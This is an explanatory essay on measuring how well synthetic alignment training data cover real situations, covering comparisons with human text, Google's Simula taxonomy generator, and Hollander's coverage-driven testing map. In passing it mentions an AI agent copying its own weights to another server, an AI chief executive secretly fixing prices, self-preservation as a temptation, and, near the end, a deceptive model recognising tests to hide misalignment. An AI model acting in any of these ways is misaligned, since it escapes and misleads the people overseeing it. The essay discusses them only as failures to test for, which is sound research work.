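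Both copies learned much the same confident style. The only difference the researchers reliably attribute to the data source is that the copy trained on synthetic dilemmas gave indirect answers 5.6 percentage points more often. That copy also sided with the narrator more often, but so did another variant trained on the novels, so the data source may not be the reason.

The experiment is a weak test of coverage. Both models were trained with the same reward, which may have determined most of what they learned, and each had only one training run. The human-written dilemmas came from just four nineteenth-century Western novels, so the experiment compared two limited sets of dilemmas.

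### What human text cannot reveal

Human writing also has gaps, as the clinicians' incomplete notes showed, and some real datasets cover less of a taxonomy than synthetic ones do. The gaps are likely to be largest for situations that only an AI agent meets, such as deciding whether to copy its own weights to another server. People don't post on advice forums about these situations, so a generated dataset could omit them and still have excellent coverage when measured against Reddit posts. Including them would lower its precision.

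Developers can partly avoid this by using human text only to look for omissions, and by reading generated examples that are unlike anything in it before discarding them. For agents, they need another reference, such as records of real tool use or scenarios written for the purpose. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) combines human-written and GPT-5-written dilemmas, and an AI agent faces the dilemma in 151 of its 307 cases. Generated material can also be broader than what people have collected. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), harmful scenarios written from the perspectives of invented users were more spread out in embedding space than the examples in most of eight existing benchmarks. But widely spread scenarios can still miss important cases.

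Embeddings are another weak point because they may capture style more than moral content. "You should tell her" and "You should not tell her" differ by one word but give opposite advice. Zhu and Lazar warn that embedding models are not sensitive to such normative differences, so they added a judge that read both rubrics. Yang and colleagues had people and models check their matches. For uses of a rope, 77% of covered pairs were clearly similar, but for fan fiction, only 32% described clearly similar events.

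A better approach is to describe the relevant features of each text, then embed the descriptions. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did this for 24 models that imitated users in coding and writing conversations. When they embedded the raw conversations, the imitations looked close to the real ones because both covered the same subjects. A large gap appeared when they instead embedded a model's descriptions of each user's behaviour, such as how the user made requests and gave feedback. In coding conversations, the divergence that reflects missing behaviours was 0.26 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.025 between two groups of real users.

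For moral data, the descriptions could cover who is affected, which values conflict and what the assistant can do. Someone has to choose these features, as Mehri and colleagues did when they chose six, and this brings back some of the work that using human text was supposed to avoid. But a short list of features is easier to write than a full list of situations, and an auditor can still find unexpected combinations.

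Popular collections also over-represent some people and some needs. Reddit's users are not representative of people in general, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that teams in a few jurisdictions write the standard safety benchmarks, in English. Calculating coverage separately for each language or group would show whether a good average hides a poor result for one of them, if the collection includes enough writing from each.

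Real requests are also repetitive. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared real and synthetic questions for a system that answered queries about things like class schedules and exam deadlines. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. Alignment data that copied the proportions of real requests would contain very few dangerous or unusual cases. This is a reason to prefer coverage, which measures whether each kind of request is present, over MAUVE, which gives higher scores when the proportions match.

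Finally, recent text labeled as human-written may be partly model-written, which would make generated data look more complete than it is. Suppose a generator covers 40% of human-written texts and all model-written ones. If models wrote 30% of the reference collection, measured coverage would be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 100%, or 58%. The replies in Russo and colleagues' data date from the second half of 2024, so some may have come from chatbots. If so, the true gap in values is probably wider than they measured. Older text avoids this problem, but it predates AI agents and so lacks people's questions about them.

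## Generating data from a taxonomy

Developers can use audits and comparisons with human text to look for gaps in data that has already been generated. They can also list the categories first and then generate examples for each one. The list is usually a taxonomy, a tree that divides a subject into categories and subcategories.

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simula, a Google system that generates data from a taxonomy. In *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world*, Davidson and Harkous (2026) object that most existing methods improve one example at a time instead of designing the dataset as a whole. They report that Simula provides the main synthetic data for the safety classifiers used with Gemini, Google's main family of models.

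### From a subject to a set of examples

Davidson and colleagues explain the steps with a dataset of stories about cats. The same steps would work for an alignment subject, such as requests to conceal information.

A model first reads a description of the dataset and proposes factors, the main ways the examples can differ. For a dataset about concealment, these could be the role of the person asking, the stakes, and who is affected. A person or another model then accepts or rejects each factor.

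The model then expands each factor into a tree, one level at a time. Roles might divide into employees, relatives and officials, and employees into accountants, nurses and school administrators. For each category, the system prompts the model for subcategories several times and pools the answers, because repeated attempts produce rarer ones. A critic reviews the pooled list alongside the neighbouring categories and can add, remove, merge or edit entries. The model can also write a plan for the next level to keep the branches similarly detailed.

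Next, the model selects which trees to combine and assigns a weight to each combination. This prevents absurd pairings, such as a horror novel for toddlers. Simula then draws a category from each selected tree to make a mix, such as "school administrator", "physical danger" and "parents".

The model turns the mix into a prompt. It might ask for a message from an administrator who wants a letter to parents that doesn't mention the asbestos in a classroom. The model writes several prompts for the same mix at once and picks one, since prompts written separately tend to end up similar. It also makes a chosen share of the prompts more complex, for example by adding that the local authority has told the school to wait for a second test.

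Finally, the model writes the example, and a critic checks it against the prompt, for instance whether the user is a school administrator and whether the danger is physical. If the example fails, the system revises or discards it. For questions with a right answer, the critic answers two separate questions, whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

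Six roles, four levels of stakes and five affected parties make 120 possible mixes. A dataset of 60 examples could include at most half of them. Simula draws mixes at random, so if all mixes were equally likely, 120 examples would include only about 63% of them.

Suppose the tree of affected parties lists people who have a right to the information, such as parents and regulators, but nobody whom disclosure would endanger. The dataset will then have no example in which a refuge worker must keep a resident's address from a violent ex-partner. The critic could correctly approve every example, since each one matches its own prompt, but a model trained on them might learn that concealment is always wrong.

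### How complete the trees are

Davidson and colleagues tested Simula's trees by comparing them with six made by experts. Three were factual, such as the periodic table, and three were conceptual, such as types of harmful online content. A model matched the entries in each pair of trees. Completeness is the share of the experts' valid entries that also appear in Simula's tree, a form of recall.

| Expert tree | Simula's completeness | Completeness from a single prompt |
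|---|---|---|
| Harmful online content | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Risks of language models | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Animal phyla and classes | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Chemical elements | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Minerals | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Simula averaged 0.78 on the conceptual trees and 0.74 on the factual ones, compared with 0.50 and 0.52 for a single prompt, so it recovered about half of what the single prompt missed. This counts against the strong form of the claim that judges can't find omissions, because Simula's tree-building critic can add missing entries. But Davidson and colleagues did not test the critic separately from the repeated proposals, so its contribution is unclear.

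The averages may overstate how well the method works. The periodic table appears many times in a model's training data, which may also include the experts' trees of harmful content and language-model risks, published in 2020 and 2022. The model's trees could be less complete for subjects that nobody has classified.

Davidson and colleagues also report a measure called "coverage", which counts both the entries the model's tree shares with the experts' tree and the valid new ones it adds. On this measure, Simula scored 2.4 for logical fallacies, although its tree lacked 27% of the experts' entries. New entries can be valuable, and they show that the experts' trees had gaps too, but they don't make up for a missing entry that a developer needs.

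Models from the same family wrote and judged the trees, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This matters most for the new entries, since the judge had no expert entry to compare them with.

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) measured recall differently in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* They had five models build trees from software-engineering material such as source code and issue reports, then compared the results with eight trees that researchers had made. One method recovered 87–90% of the human categories, and a much cheaper one recovered 77–85%. These scores aren't directly comparable with Simula's, because this measure gives credit for similar wording. The methods also started from real documents instead of a description. A developer with a collection of real requests could build a tree from them in the same way, although it might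 miss situations that the requests don't include.

### How losses build up

If a category near the top of a tree is missing, all its subcategories are missing too. Suppose a complete tree has five main branches, each with five smaller branches that each hold five situations, for 125 situations in all. If the model finds four of every five entries at each level, it gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 situations, or about 51% of the total.

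Simula's completeness scores already count entries at every level, so multiplying them again for depth would count the same omissions twice. But combining trees reduces coverage further. If the trees for role, stakes and affected party each contain 78% of the relevant entries, together they can produce only 0.78³, or 47%, of the possible combinations.

The loss from a missing factor is harder to measure. If nobody proposes "whether the assistant has tools" as a factor, the generator may write every example as ordinary chat, and counting the examples by role or stakes would not reveal the gap.

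A fixed quota of scenarios per theme can also leave out important ones. *ANDES* (2026) generates training data from a tree with 72 topics, 394 themes and 1,182 scenarios, an average of exactly three scenarios per theme. If every theme has the same quota, a theme with ten important scenarios would lose seven of them.

Deeper trees are still useful. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used category trees to write test questions about medical advice and self-harm. Questions based on three levels of categories caused more failures in the tested models than questions based on two.

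The third level was also the hardest to check. Reviewers agreed at least 90% of the time about the first two levels of model-written trees, but disagreed significantly about the third. Rashid and colleagues therefore trained a model on 2,576 expert-written examples, which raised the accuracy of its third-level entries from 60% to 88%. This accuracy is a form of precision, the share of listed entries that are correct, so it doesn't show whether the list is missing entries.

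One way to look for missing categories is to apply the tree to real conversations and count the cases that fit only under "other". In *Safety Nudges* (2026), three people used a list of chatbot problems to label 100 real conversations. Four of their 111 labels, or 3.6%, were "other". This suggests the list covers common problems well, but a sample of 100 conversations would miss most rare problems. People may also force an unusual case into the nearest category, or fail to notice a problem that the list doesn't name.

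### What the item-level critic changed

Davidson and colleagues generated data with several versions of Simula and measured the variety in samples of 1,000 examples. Their measures were the average distance between embeddings, both across the whole sample and among close neighbours, and the share of the tree's categories that appeared.

Sampling from deeper levels of the trees was crucial for diversity across the whole dataset. Writing several prompts for each mix increased diversity among neighbouring examples. Adding the critic that checks individual examples did not significantly change diversity on any measure.

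This is direct evidence that item-by-item judging leaves omissions in place, though the same critic did improve quality. When Davidson and colleagues had it check a model's answers to high-school exam questions in English, it rejected 46 of 624, and accuracy rose from about 91% to 94%.

The result is limited partly because the critic rejected only 2–9% of the examples in four of the five datasets used for training, so it could do little to change the mix of subjects there. It also checked only whether an example met the requirements in its prompt and, for questions with a right answer, whether the answer was correct. A critic instructed to look for missing kinds of situation might have had a different effect.

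Davidson and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on cybersecurity, law, school maths and multilingual exam questions, using up to 512,000 examples per dataset. The full system almost always gave the best results. But deeper trees alone did not beat the simplest version on law, and did slightly worse on maths. The critic significantly improved results on the multilingual exams, though it rejected only 3% of those examples.

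Broad coverage therefore helped most when combined with varied prompts, and a few wrong examples could matter as much as missing ones. None of these tasks tested values or conduct, so the results are only indirect evidence about alignment data.

### Whether synthetic data cover more than real data

Davidson and colleagues also report that real datasets almost always covered fewer of the trees' categories than Simula's data did, and that the difference grew at deeper levels. They conclude that the real data miss large parts of each subject, but only "assuming our taxonomies describe comprehensive coverage of the target domain".

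That assumption favours the synthetic data, because the same kind of model wrote the categories and the examples, and the generator's prompts came directly from those categories. Real examples could do worse because they miss categories in the tree or because they cover subjects for which it has no category.

For instance, suppose a tree has 100 categories. The synthetic data cover 90 of them and the real data cover 60, so the synthetic data appear far more complete. But if the real data also contain 40 relevant kinds of example that the tree omits, the full list has 140 entries. The real data cover 100, or 71%, and the synthetic data cover 90, or 64%.

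Measured by embedding distance, which doesn't depend on the tree, some real datasets were more varied than the synthetic ones and others were less varied. A fairer test of coverage would use categories from a third source, or reverse the comparison by looking for human examples that the generator missed.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the second of these in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, with more than two million YouTube comments. They grouped the human comments on each video into aspects, such as technical comparisons or jokes, and had models write comments for each aspect. They used human comments from 2018 and 2019 to avoid AI-written ones.

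Using aspects and several models together brought the generated comments closer to the human ones. For a video game trailer, these comments covered niche subjects such as the game's catchphrase, while a single model without aspects missed several groups of human comments. The generated comments were still less varied than the human ones.

This was a generous test because the list of aspects came from the human comments the models were supposed to match, yet the models still fell short. A developer who plans a dataset from a model's own list has less help, so the dataset would probably cover human writing even less well.

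### A coverage map borrowed from self-driving cars

Simula makes a plan and then generates data to fill it, whereas engineers who test self-driving cars keep revising their test plan as they find failures. They can't test every possible journey, so they choose dimensions such as weather, road type and other drivers' behaviour, and track how often their tests cover each combination. This method is called coverage-driven verification.

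In Foretellix's *Coverage driven alignment* (2026), Yoav Hollander proposes a similar map for alignment, to build on the training methods of Kutasov and colleagues. Developers would use the map to decide what to include in the training data and which situations to test.

Hollander has a commercial interest in the method as founder and chief technology officer of Foretellix, which helps companies verify self-driving vehicles. Hollander also helped originate coverage-driven verification. In the version for the Effective Altruism Forum, Hollander calls the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result" and says that the alignment side is reasoning by analogy.

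The suggested dimensions are the type of temptation, what the model knows, complicating factors, the agent's role, severity, and the principle at stake. Each has a list of possible values. For temptation, these might be self-preservation, reputation and profit.

If each of the six dimensions had five values, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 full combinations. Hollander suggests starting with pairs of dimensions and choosing the other values at random. Six dimensions make 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the map would have 375 "buckets". Each scenario has a value for every dimension, so it counts towards 15 buckets, one for each pair.

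For each bucket, developers record what share of the planned tests they have run and how often the model failed. Hollander illustrates this with a table of invented figures. In one row, developers have run 23% of the planned tests of an AI chief executive tempted by profit, with a failure rate of 0.5%. In another, they have run 95% of the planned tests of an AI researcher tempted by reputation, with a failure rate of 5.2%.

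The count helps readers judge how reliable the failure rate is. If 23% meant 200 runs, a rate of 0.5% would be a single failure, and the true rate could still be above 2%. The researcher's bucket needs better training, but the chief executive's bucket needs more tests first.

Pairs can miss failures that depend on three or more values. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how many they miss in a different setting, where models answered questions about photographs. Wan and Wang degraded both the photographs and the wording of the questions, in 400 combinations. For two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed every test with one change failed under at least one combination.

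A set of 25 tests that included every pair of values found only 53–57% of those vulnerable questions. Starting with the most severe combinations found 65–68%, and following an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The result supports Hollander's suggestion that developers should use failures to decide what to test next, although blurred pictures and misspelled words are very different from moral dilemmas.

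### Revising the map

Hollander's process begins with a few training stories for each bucket. Developers train the model, test it, and add more stories to address any failures. They then have the model practice realistic tasks at length, which may weaken its alignment, and test every bucket again before deciding whether to release it.

Suppose an AI chief executive quietly fixes prices with a competitor in one simulation. Hollander would vary the details of that run to find out how widely the behaviour occurs. If the taxonomy already has a category for this kind of situation, the developer adds training stories to it. If it doesn't, the developer has found what Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, calls "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want".

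A spec bug of this kind is an omission from the reference list itself. Hollander accepts that nobody can list such bugs in advance. Random variation within the buckets may expose some of them, and developers can look for others in antitrust cases and corporate scandals, much as car engineers read accident databases. After release, developers can also record which buckets real use falls into.

A discovery may then lead developers to change the taxonomy. They can split a category, as when short-term and long-term profit lead to different behaviour, or give it more weight. They can also add a dimension, such as coordination between several AI agents. But a simulation without other companies can't reveal price-fixing, however many times developers run it.

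Hollander considers the number of possible dimensions the hardest problem. An AI chief executive could run a restaurant or a chain of vending machines, and each business raises its own issues. Building a separate map for every type of business might work but could be too expensive.

### Whether good character makes a map unnecessary

A commenter, David, argued that this work is mostly unnecessary if developers try to give a model good character, as Anthropic does. He reasoned that we don't expect chief executives to become more ethical as they gain experience, so taking a model through more situations may not improve its character either. He thought the map could still help developers who use other approaches, or help Anthropic check whether later training had damaged the model's character.

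Hollander replied that the map is meant to show where character training worked and where it failed. An instruction to have good character doesn't mention price-fixing or rules that change halfway through a campaign. Hollander therefore argued that relying on character makes systematic testing more important, because that approach leaves more situations unexamined.

The reply supports testing with the map more strongly than it supports training on every bucket. Evidence that models apply principles to new situations supports David on training, since a few well-explained examples may cover many buckets. But models generalise unevenly, and developers can learn where they fail to generalise only by testing. Even then, the map doesn't directly help with situations missing from it.

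Hollander concedes that the method is much weaker against a model that is already misaligned and hides it. Such a model could recognise a test and behave well, which would make the failure rates in the map misleadingly low. More varied and realistic tests would be harder to recognise, but Hollander says they would not defeat a sufficiently capable deceptive model.

Hollander compares this to the difference between preventing car accidents and stopping hackers. Accident rates are useful for estimating risk, but a hacker who knows of one weakness can exploit it every time. Testing at several points during training might catch a model before it becomes deceptive. In a later Foretellix post, *When is misalignment just a bug*, Hollander remains much less confident about strategic deception than about failures that resemble ordinary bugs.
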